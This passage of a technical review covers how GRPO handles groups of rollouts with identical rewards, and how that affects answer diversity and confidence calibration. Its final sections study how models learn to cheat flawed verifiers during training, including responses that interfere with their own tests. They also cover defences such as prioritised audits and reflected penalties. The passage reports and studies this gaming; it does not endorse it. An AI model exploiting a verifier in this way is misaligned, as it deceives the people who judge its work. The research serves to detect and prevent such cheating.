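*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with such bonuses. An unusual answer raises the bonuses of the other answers as well as its own, because they now have something to differ from. This raises the group mean, which GRPO subtracts from each answer's reward, so GRPO penalises the unusual answer for making the rest of the group more diverse. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each answer can gain only by beating the others.

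For a bonus based on the distance between pairs of answers, an answer's effect on its own reward and its total effect on the others are equal. The gradient of the group's average reward counts both, with a combined weight of 2. GRPO instead multiplies the effect on the others by $-1/(G-1)$, which leaves a combined weight of $1 - 1/(G-1)$. The fraction of the intended weight that remains is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

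This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches 1/2. In a group of two, two different correct answers earn equal bonuses, so the group still has zero variance. In a larger all-correct group, this kind of bonus still pushes in the right direction, and standard-deviation normalisation offsets its lost strength. The loss matters in mixed groups, where the bonus for variety competes with the reward for correctness. Multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four, or by 7/3 for groups of eight, makes up for the loss. No multiplier works for groups of two, or for rewards that multiply an answer's quality by its distance from the others.

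Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, gives each answer credit for how much it changes the whole group's reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended requests with a reward for quality multiplied by diversity. Before training, the model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. With groups of two, GRPO reduced this to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. With groups of eight, GRPO gave 3.51 and Team-GRPO 4.55. GRPO's individual answers were better on average, scoring 9.04 compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO with groups of two. In another test, the model had to match the spread of human opinions in surveys. GRPO with groups of two raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49 by concentrating on the majority opinion, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. Neither experiment used problems with right and wrong answers, so it is unknown how much Team-GRPO would help in mathematics.

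### Bringing back a lost method

A variety bonus can only reward a solution that appears in the group. d'Aliberti and colleagues propose *Re:Max*, which instead saves one correct example of each solution it finds and trains on all the saved examples equally often. The policy therefore keeps training on a rare solution even if it stops producing it. A model with half a billion parameters scored 90% higher on pass@8 with Re:Max than with Dr. GRPO, averaged over the five kinds of task in ModeBench, and its correct answers covered 1.9 times as many solutions. Groups also had non-zero advantages more often, which suggests that preserving variety can reduce the number of zero-variance groups. Re:Max requires extra training updates and cannot save a solution that the model has never found.

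*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) uses problems the model already solves well to look for new methods. When enough answers in a group are correct, the trainer shows the model one of its solutions and asks for one that uses a different method. A judging model checks the new solution, and the trainer then trains the policy on it and an old one. On hard MATH problems, this added an average of 0.25 correct methods per problem but lowered pass@1 from 69.7% to 55.5% at one checkpoint. Starting the procedure later in training raised the best pass@16 on a harder benchmark from 41.3% to 46.0%, although later scores fluctuated.

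### How much of the loss comes from zero-variance groups?

In plain GRPO without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, zero-variance groups contribute no gradient, so they don't directly reduce the diversity of answers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports such a run in which pass@256 fell below the base model's on all four benchmarks, including a drop from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500. Rath and colleagues also found less varied answers after GRPO, even though they had removed problems with zero-variance groups before training.

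The answer changes if the trainer gives all-correct groups a positive advantage. The same study of overtraining tested this with a method that gives wrong answers −1 and correct answers a smaller positive advantage in every group:

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
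| All groups, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| All-correct groups left out, 20 epochs | 36.5% | 77.6% | 32.6% | 80.2% |
| All groups, 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |

Leaving out the all-correct groups recovered about four fifths of the lost pass@256 on both benchmarks but nothing on MATH-500, and it reduced pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. Stopping after five epochs had a similar effect, so part of the recovery may come from less training. Each result is from a single run. A positive advantage for all-correct groups does not always hurt, since RL-ZVP, the entropy-based method described earlier, raised pass@8.

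*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to reinforcement learning in general. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, which penalises a policy strongly for giving wrong answers but only weakly for ignoring some of the correct ones. The exact optimum would still keep the correct answers in the base model's proportions. The loss of diversity must therefore arise before training reaches that optimum, as the sampling argument of Lochab and colleagues also implies.

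In a full training pipeline, earlier stages can matter more than reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt differed at successive stages of training Olmo 3. The models first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally went through reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

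| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for at most a small part of the average loss, but its effect varies widely between tasks. On GSM8K, it lowered the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. The figure for RL-Zero is high partly because that training changed the model so little. The RL-Zero versions got 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

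Some of the lost diversity was variety among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop in diversity remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

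## Does group-relative training make models overconfident?

GRPO can make a model badly overconfident when it states probabilities for uncertain events. The cause is standard-deviation normalisation, which only matters in groups whose rewards differ. Zero-variance groups instead leave false confidence uncorrected when the reward only marks answers right or wrong. How much harm this does is unclear, because there is no direct evidence.

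### Confidence and how to reward it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. To compute it, evaluators group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 0.40.

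A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

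Confidence can mean the number a model states, the probability it gives to its own tokens, or how often its sampled answers agree. These measures can differ. For example, a model may give the same wrong answer eight times, which suggests certainty, while stating only 50% confidence each time. The loss of diversity described earlier can raise agreement without changing the stated confidence.

To train stated confidence, the trainer needs a reward that pays best for honesty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating one's true probability is the only way to get the highest expected score. The Brier score is one example. If the model states $c$ and the outcome $z$ is 1 or 0, the reward is $-(c-z)^2$. With a true probability $p$, its expected value is

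$$-p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest at $c = p$. If $p$ is 70%, stating 70% earns −0.21 on average, 90% earns −0.25 and 100% earns −0.30. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. The plain distance $-|c-z|$ is not. Under that rule, stating 70% earns −0.42 and stating 100% earns −0.30, so it pays to overclaim.

### False confidence that training does not correct

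If a model answers a question wrongly eight times and states 95% confidence each time, a right-or-wrong reward does nothing to correct the false confidence. Eight correct answers with a stated confidence of 55% aren't reinforced either.

Groups with both correct and incorrect answers do not correct overconfidence either, because a wrong answer gets the same advantage whether the model states 95% or 20% confidence. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, a reward for correctness alone does not depend on confidence. Training can still change stated confidence as a side effect. If the model tends to state higher confidence when it is correct, reinforcing correct answers also reinforces high confidence.

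RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, adds the Brier score to the reward for correctness:

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

Suppose the reward is the negative squared error of the model's stated confidence, and all eight answers in a group are wrong. If seven state 90% confidence and one states 50%, the rewards are −0.81 and −0.25. The 50% answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the model learns to state lower confidence. If all eight answers are correct, the signs reverse. But if all eight are wrong and state 90%, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group does nothing to correct the overconfidence.

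Such ties are probably common. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, even for wrong answers, and was below 50% for fewer than 5% of answers. If a model gives its most common confidence value 90% of the time, all eight answers share that value in 43% of groups.

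They also prove that rare values are slow to catch on. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $\eta_i$ the logit for that value, $u_i$ its expected Brier reward and $J$ the average reward over all values. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the favourite value has a probability of 99%, the absolute gradients on all the logits add up to at most 0.02, however wrong the favourite is. The proof leaves out standard-deviation normalisation, which enlarges the update when a rare value appears, though the model still has to sample that value first. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which used GRPO to lower confidence on wrong answers, likewise describes the update as redistributing probability among answers that the model already produces.

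### How normalisation produces extreme predictions

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found a stronger effect in groups with reward variance. The models predicted the probability of a random event, and the reward was the logarithmic score. The trainer scores every rollout in a group against the same observed outcome, so the group has zero variance only if all rollouts state the same probability.

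The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down one gene in human cells would strongly affect a set of other genes. The outcomes came from laboratory data, and each group had four rollouts.

| Method | Simulated questions: calibration error | AUROC | Gene experiments: calibration error | AUROC |
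|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the simulated questions, training with GRPO led to predictions of 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above it. The error of 0.239 is what such predictions should produce if the true probabilities are spread evenly. Accuracy, which only measures whether a prediction falls on the right side of 50%, was 75% for all four methods, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. Clipping was not the cause, since the results barely changed with tighter clipping or with one update per batch instead of ten.

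The gene result may overstate the harm in practice. The GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec tested the model at the same late step as the other methods to see where its predictions would settle. Stopping earlier would probably have given a better model.

A small example shows how the bias arises. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the rollouts in a group state 70% while the other half state 90%:

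| Outcome | Chance | Score for stating 70% | Score for stating 90% | Advantage of 90%, mean-centred | Advantage of 90%, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| It does not | 30% | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without normalisation, training favours the calibrated prediction of 70%, because a more extreme prediction's large loss when the event doesn't happen outweighs its frequent small gains. Normalisation makes the loss and the gains the same size, so training favours the more extreme prediction, which is closer to the outcome 70% of the time.

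The general derivation follows the same lines. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the scores of a prediction when the event does and does not happen, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the policy's average scores in those two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ their standard deviations. The true advantage is

$$p\,(r_1 - \mu_1) + (1-p)\,(r_0 - \mu_0)$$

Subtracting the group mean preserves this, up to the constant $(G-1)/G$. With normalisation, the expected advantage in a large group is approximately

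$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,(r_1 - \mu_1) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,(r_0 - \mu_0)$$

When predictions cluster above 50%, scores vary more if the event does not happen, so $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$. GRPO then gives less weight to the outcomes that penalize overconfidence. As the policy becomes more extreme, the imbalance grows, which strengthens the bias. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with that score.

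### Forecasting events without normalisation

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained with the Brier score and extended the theory to events with more than two outcomes. They used GRPO without normalisation to train the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air, which searched dated news articles and forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market. On 230 later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier loss (lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

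They prove when normalisation changes the probabilities that a model should report. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if $k$ happens. Leaving aside the tiny constant in the denominator, normalised training in large groups aims at probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This target is correct only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal. In the example above, they are 0.126 and 0.549, so the target is 91% instead of 70%. The target also moves whenever the policy changes. Normalisation makes forecasts more extreme if the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, but in other cases it can make them less extreme or shift probability between outcomes. The proof assumes all rollouts have the same evidence, but in real training each rollout finds its own articles.

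To test the theory, Ye and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in normalisation, and compared them on 3,188 forecasts:

| Training reward | Brier loss, normalised | Brier loss, not normalised | Invalid forecasts, normalised | Invalid forecasts, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Both normalised models performed worse than the untrained one. The one trained on the logarithmic score did slightly worse than giving every outcome the same probability, which has a loss of 0.771. Invalid forecasts, which receive the worst possible score, account for about half of the gap in the first row but none of it in the second. Among valid forecasts, the accuracy of the top choice did not differ significantly, but the normalised models were overconfident.

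*ALPHABET* and the work of Bereket and Leskovec are good evidence against normalisation when a model predicts uncertain events. But both concern groups whose rewards differ, so they do not show that zero-variance groups cause overconfidence.

*When Right Meets Wrong* also omits normalisation when it applies a method called reward-confidence correction, but there "confidence" means how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The method computes the covariance between this quantity and the reward within a group, and subtracts twice that covariance from every advantage. In a zero-variance group the covariance is zero, so the advantages remain zero. The correction reduced the variance of the gradient by about a third, but the paper does not measure calibration.

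### Do confidence rewards work?

Training on correctness alone seems to raise stated confidence by a few points. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 90% to 95%. AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so after training its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

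The paper's main evidence for growing overconfidence uses token probabilities instead. The paper reports that calibration error restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while the full calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. By the paper's definition, the restricted error is part of the full error and cannot exceed it, but both reported values do, so the numbers must come from some other calculation and are weak evidence that overconfidence grew.

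Wang and colleagues tested several confidence rewards on the same base model, using eight mathematics benchmarks and eight of general reasoning. Calibration errors are in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Correctness reward only | 64.2% | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5 | 31.2 |
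| DCPO | 64.7% | 12.2 | 32.4 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 10.4 | 17.3 |

Confidence rewards more than halved the calibration error in mathematics, but the model's confidence still fell too little on harder problems. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' CalibSFT method addresses this before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a confidence target that averages its correctness (1 or 0) and the question's success rate. The model then learns to state these targets, training on an equal number of examples for each target value so that later groups contain a wider range of confidence. The model learns to imitate the reasoning only in correct answers. CalibSFT lowered the calibration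 error of all five confidence-reward methods in the study.

Ma and colleagues introduced DCPO, which gives each answer two advantages. One depends on correctness and applies to the reasoning, and the other depends on the stated confidence and applies only to the tokens that state it. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model can therefore still learn to lower its confidence, as long as the answers state different confidence levels.

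DCPO's confidence reward is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target that mixes the answer's correctness with the group's success rate. This is not a strictly proper scoring rule. If the two are weighted equally, a model that is right 80% of the time and cannot tell which answers are right earns the most reward by stating 90%. Measured calibration was still good in the original experiments, with an average error of 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR.

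Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding correctness and calibration together lowers accuracy, because the two gradients conflict in an overconfident model. The evidence for this is mixed. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8%, and a GRPO model that also stated its confidence scored 40.0%. But RLCR was more accurate than that model on three of the five benchmarks, and only 0.9 points below it on average. In Wang and colleagues' runs, RLCR was slightly more accurate in mathematics than training on correctness alone.

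### What groups tied in correctness could teach

Questions that a model always or never solves give the clearest evidence of when it should be confident. In CalibSFT's data, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, which under the halfway formula happens only when all 50 answers to a question are right or all are wrong. A right-or-wrong reward would give no gradient on those samples, even with groups of 50. CalibSFT learns from them, but it also learns from every other question, so its gains do not isolate the effect of these questions.

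The closest evidence that discarding zero-variance groups does harm comes from supervised training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) taught Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to state a confidence based on how its sampled answers had turned out. The first training set included only questions whose most common answer was correct, so almost all the confidence targets were high, and the training failed. A second version used all 2,000 questions, of which 84.6% had either zero or ten correct answers out of ten. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. That is still a weak signal, and the researchers devised the second version after seeing the first one fail.

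A trainer that filters groups by correctness could cause the same problem in reinforcement learning, because it would discard the all-wrong groups, from which a model can learn to state lower confidence when given a confidence reward. Keeping those groups is not enough if the trainer also normalises rewards. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 99% in the other half, whether or not they are right. Under RLCR's reward, an answer that states 99% instead of 90% gets 0.01 more if it is correct and 0.17 less if it is wrong, so stating 90% gets a higher reward on average.

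But normalisation acts here as it does on the brevity bonus described earlier. In the 43% of groups of eight that are all correct, the difference of 0.01 becomes an advantage gap of at least 2. In a group with one wrong answer, the penalty of 0.17 becomes a gap of only about 0.26. Training therefore favours stating 99% confidence. On problems that the model usually fails, it favours stating too little confidence for the same reason. Ma and colleagues observed that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards extreme values, although they attribute this to the noise in right-or-wrong labels.

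No experiment found so far isolates the effect of zero-variance groups on calibration. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with a confidence reward and without normalisation, one with the groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect and one without them. The test would then compare the two copies' calibration error on problems that the model usually fails.

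## How do zero-variance groups affect reward hacking?

A zero-variance group has no reward gradient, so it cannot reinforce cheating. But if all honest attempts at a problem fail, a single rollout that exploits the verifier gets the largest advantage GRPO can give. Once every rollout cheats, the group has zero variance again, and penalising all of them equally still produces no gradient. No study found so far varies filtering or dynamic sampling and measures reward hacking, so their effect on cheating can only be inferred.

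### One prompt in three stages

Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, but a flaw in the verifier lets some wrong programs pass. The model exploits the flaw in one of every 1,000 rollouts, and the trainer samples 16 rollouts per group.

At first, about 98% of groups contain 16 honest failures, so the reward teaches the model nothing.

Eventually one rollout passes by cheating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the advantage of each passing rollout when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group pass:

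$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(G-k)}{G\,k}}$$

A lone pass among 16 rollouts gets a normalised advantage of 3.75. The paper proves that no rollout in a group of 16 can get a larger one, whatever the rewards. The advantage formula uses the sample standard deviation, as verl does.

As training reinforces the cheat, more rollouts use it, until all 16 pass. If every pass is a cheat, the advantages are:

| Passes out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Sum over the passes, divided by 16 |
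|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +3.75 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.68 | 0.42 |
| 8 | +0.97 | 0.48 |
| 15 | +0.25 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A cheating response is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group, but the total reinforcement of cheating peaks when half the group cheats. When all 16 responses cheat, the reward no longer encourages or discourages cheating, so it doesn't move the model back towards honest attempts.

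GRPO reinforces a cheat less when other rollouts in the group succeed honestly. If 12 rollouts solve the problem and one cheats, the cheat's advantage is 0.47, an eighth of what it would be if the cheat were the only success. Training therefore reinforces a cheat most strongly on problems where the group would otherwise be all wrong. An honest rollout that was the only success in its group would get the same advantage, since the verifier scores both as passes.

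A prompt can also skip the middle stage, because a cheat learned on one problem may work on others with the same flaw. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a simulator of how cheating spreads during training, including from one prompt to another. The prompts with the strongest estimated influence on others were not simply those where the model took shortcuts most often.

### The same stages in a small experiment

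Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured a similar sequence. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote short texts under explicit rules, such as a fixed number of sentences. The trainer added a reward for using one arbitrary word, which the prompts never mentioned.

The variance of the hidden reward started close to zero, rose steeply as the word spread to about half of the responses over roughly 20 steps, then fell back to zero as nearly all responses used it. In every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word. This fits the table above, where the total push is largest at an even split.

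The speed depended on how much the model could still learn from the stated task:

| Reward for the stated task | Its level during training | Steps until half of responses used the word |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
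| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the honest reward was nearly the same for every response. As with the length and format rewards above, a tie in the main reward leaves the secondary one to determine the update. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that a secondary reward could climb towards its maximum while correctness collapsed. Prime Intellect gives only one result per setting, so the gap between 51 and 58 steps could be chance, though the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

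A low starting rate delayed the takeover but did not prevent it. In a separate story-writing task, a word that appeared in 7.81% of initial responses appeared in half of responses after 11 steps. Another word started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% after 100 steps.

### Could dynamic sampling make cheating worse?

Dynamic sampling should keep a group in which only one response earns a reward, even if it does so by cheating, and discard groups in which every response is wrong and none cheats. This is an inference from its filtering rule, not an experimental result.

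Suppose all the problems are too hard for the model to solve, and it cheats in 0.5% of rollouts. With groups of 16, about 7.7% of groups contain a cheat. A plain GRPO batch of 64 prompts would have about five such groups. Dynamic sampling would go through about 830 prompts and fill all 64 places with groups in which the only passes are cheats.

Each gradient step would then push the model about 13 times as hard towards cheating, but it would also use 13 times as many rollouts, so dynamic sampling should speed up cheating more per step than per rollout. The push towards any honest successes in the data would grow by the same factor.

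Resampling the same prompt until something passes seems riskier. If the model never solves a problem honestly and cheats in 1% of rollouts, the chance of sampling at least one cheat is 7.7% in one group of eight and 33% across five groups. Resampling therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model passes only by cheating.

At the third stage, discarding groups in which every response cheats changes little, because their reward gradient is already zero. Permanently retiring prompts with a high pass rate could do more harm, since the trainer would treat a problem as mastered when every response to it cheats. The model would then not see that problem again, even if someone later repaired the verifier. Methods that give a positive advantage to groups in which every response passes would keep reinforcing the cheat.

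The closest experiment is in *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a language model for both accuracy and speed. When every answer in a group is wrong, the speed reward dominates, and the paper reports that this often leads to reward hacking. Its version of dynamic sampling drops groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Training was stable with this filter but eventually collapsed without it. However, the comparison tracks reward, which can rise even when the model is reward hacking, so it doesn't show whether the filter reduced hacking.

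Deng and colleagues measured cheating directly in 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They varied the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate, among other settings, but did not test filtering. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

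More rollouts per prompt could bring the onset forward. Larger groups are a common way to reduce zero-variance groups, but they also make it more likely that a group contains a rare cheat. If the model cheats with a small probability $h$ and never succeeds honestly, a group contains a lone cheat with probability of about $Gh$, and the total push in that group is about $1/\sqrt{G}$. The expected push towards cheating is therefore about

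$$h\sqrt{G}$$

Going from 16 to 64 rollouts doubles it. A rare honest solution would benefit equally, but a common one gains little, so larger groups shift training towards rare ways of passing.

Training on easy problems first also made reward hacking start earlier than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest successes compete with the cheat. They used their simulator to choose four other orderings of the same problems, and in real training these delayed the start of reward hacking by 96.6% on average. The initial rate of cheating alone did not predict when cheating would take over.

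### Scoring a caught cheat as a failure

The obvious response to a cheat is to give it the same score as a failed answer. If the only passes in a group are cheats, this makes all the rewards equal, so training on that group no longer reinforces cheating but doesn't discourage it either.

Li and colleagues propose a stronger penalty. If a pass earns $a$ and an ordinary failure earns $b$, a caught cheat earns

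$$2b - a$$

This value is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. If the trainer catches every cheat in such a group, every reward changes from $r$ to $2b - r$. The deviations from the group mean change sign, the standard deviation stays the same, and every advantage reverses. With rewards of 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a failure, a group of four cheats and twelve failures has these advantages:

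| Reward for a caught cheat | Advantage of a cheat | Advantage of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (scored as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With standard-deviation normalisation, almost any reward below 0.5 has the same effect in this group, just as the size of the brevity bonus made no difference in an all-correct group. A penalty of −0.25 also suppressed cheating in the one run that used it.

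The reversal needs at least one rollout that did not cheat. If all 16 cheat and all 16 receive −2.5, the group still has zero variance. Auditing only some of them creates reward differences between caught and uncaught cheats, but on average these do not push the model away from cheating. If the 16 passes include some honest solutions, a full audit breaks the tie in favour of the honest ones.

The two ways of scoring gave very different results in training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice site, in an environment where a response could interfere with its own testing. The full set of tests served as the strong verifier. Training began from a checkpoint that cheated in 24.2% of rollouts and lasted 40 steps, with 16 groups of 16 rollouts per step. The table gives the cheating rate over the last ten steps of single runs:

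| Groups audited at each step | Reward for a caught cheat | Cheating rate | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.4% | 0 |
| 8 random groups with at least one pass | Same as a failure | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes | Same as a failure | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 groups with the fewest passes | Reflected penalty | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All groups | Same as a failure | 3.1% | 5,161 |

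Auditing every pass and scoring cheats as failures is equivalent to repairing the verifier partway through training. In three further runs, this left cheating rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%, while the reflected penalty with full audits reduced the rate to zero in all three. Cheating persisted with the repaired verifier partly because some responses interfered with their testing and also solved the problem. These still counted as correct, so training continued to reinforce the interference.

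### Which groups to audit first

A strong verifier may take too many resources to run on every response that passes. The advantage formula suggests that it is most useful in groups where few responses pass. If the only passing response in a group of 16 is a cheat, one check that catches it changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. In a group of 15 cheats and one failure, each check reverses an advantage of only 0.25.

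Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups in order, starting with the fewest passes, until they had checked a fixed share of all passes. They compared this with auditing groups in random order under the same reflected penalty. That share was 33% on LeetCode and 28% on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles introduced in *Countdown-Code* (2026). For the puzzles, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from a checkpoint that cheated about a quarter of the time.

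| Problems | Order of audits | Cheating, last ten steps | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, three runs | Fewest passes first | 0.00% to 0.16% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| | Random groups | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Countdown-Code, one run | Fewest passes first | 0.08% | 1,403 |
| | Random groups | 50.1% | 2,368 |
| | Every pass | 0.12% | 5,089 |

On LeetCode, an audit that started with the groups with the fewest passes used 53% as many checks as one that chose groups at random. The audit budget is a share of passes, so the number of checks falls when cheating falls. Auditing single passes at random also failed, with cheating rates of 45.6% to 55.8% late in training. On Countdown-Code, starting with the groups with the fewest passes used 28% as many checks as a full audit, and accuracy on held-out puzzles was within about two points of the full audit's in each of three runs.

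Another approach audits individual passes at random and enlarges the penalty to make up for the cheats it misses. Standard-deviation normalisation largely cancels the larger penalty. In a Countdown-Code group with four cheats and four failures, if one cheat is caught, it gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught cheats still get +0.59 each. One run with normalisation ended with 19.1% cheating, compared with 0.8% without it. Even without normalisation, models trained with random audits were 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on held-out puzzles than models trained by auditing the groups with the fewest passes first.

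The order of audits matters most before cheating is widespread. On LeetCode, when caught cheats scored the same as failures, the share of cheats in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. Groups with few passes then contained no more cheats than random groups. The audit budget also has to be large enough. In runs from the usual starting checkpoint, checking 20% of passes suppressed cheating both times, but checking 10% left cheating rates of 40.2% and 45.0%. In a run from a later checkpoint, checking 20% still left a rate of 31.3%.

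These results come from short runs in two environments, started after cheating had emerged, and they depend on the strong verifier being reliable. If that verifier also has a flaw, training would push the model towards exploiting it.

Preventing cheating from the start avoids having to reverse it later. In *Countdown-Code*, removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. Before training *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its developers had an agent search their programming environments for exploits, and they repaired the environments until the agent could find no more.

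### When cheating replaces correct answers

Cheating does not always replace failures. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained Qwen2-0.5B to convert six digits into six pairs of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a mostly wrong hint that ended in the correct pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before this training, the model had learned from a mixture of correct, cheating and rejected examples.

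Over 20 rounds of GRPO, with two groups of eight rollouts per round, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern, as did a second starting mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The final model was close to the third stage. If rollouts pass 99.4% of the time, at least 95% of groups of eight are unanimous, and at least 90% of rounds contain only unanimous groups. The trainer skips the gradient step in those rounds, so further GRPO training would do little to restore correctness.

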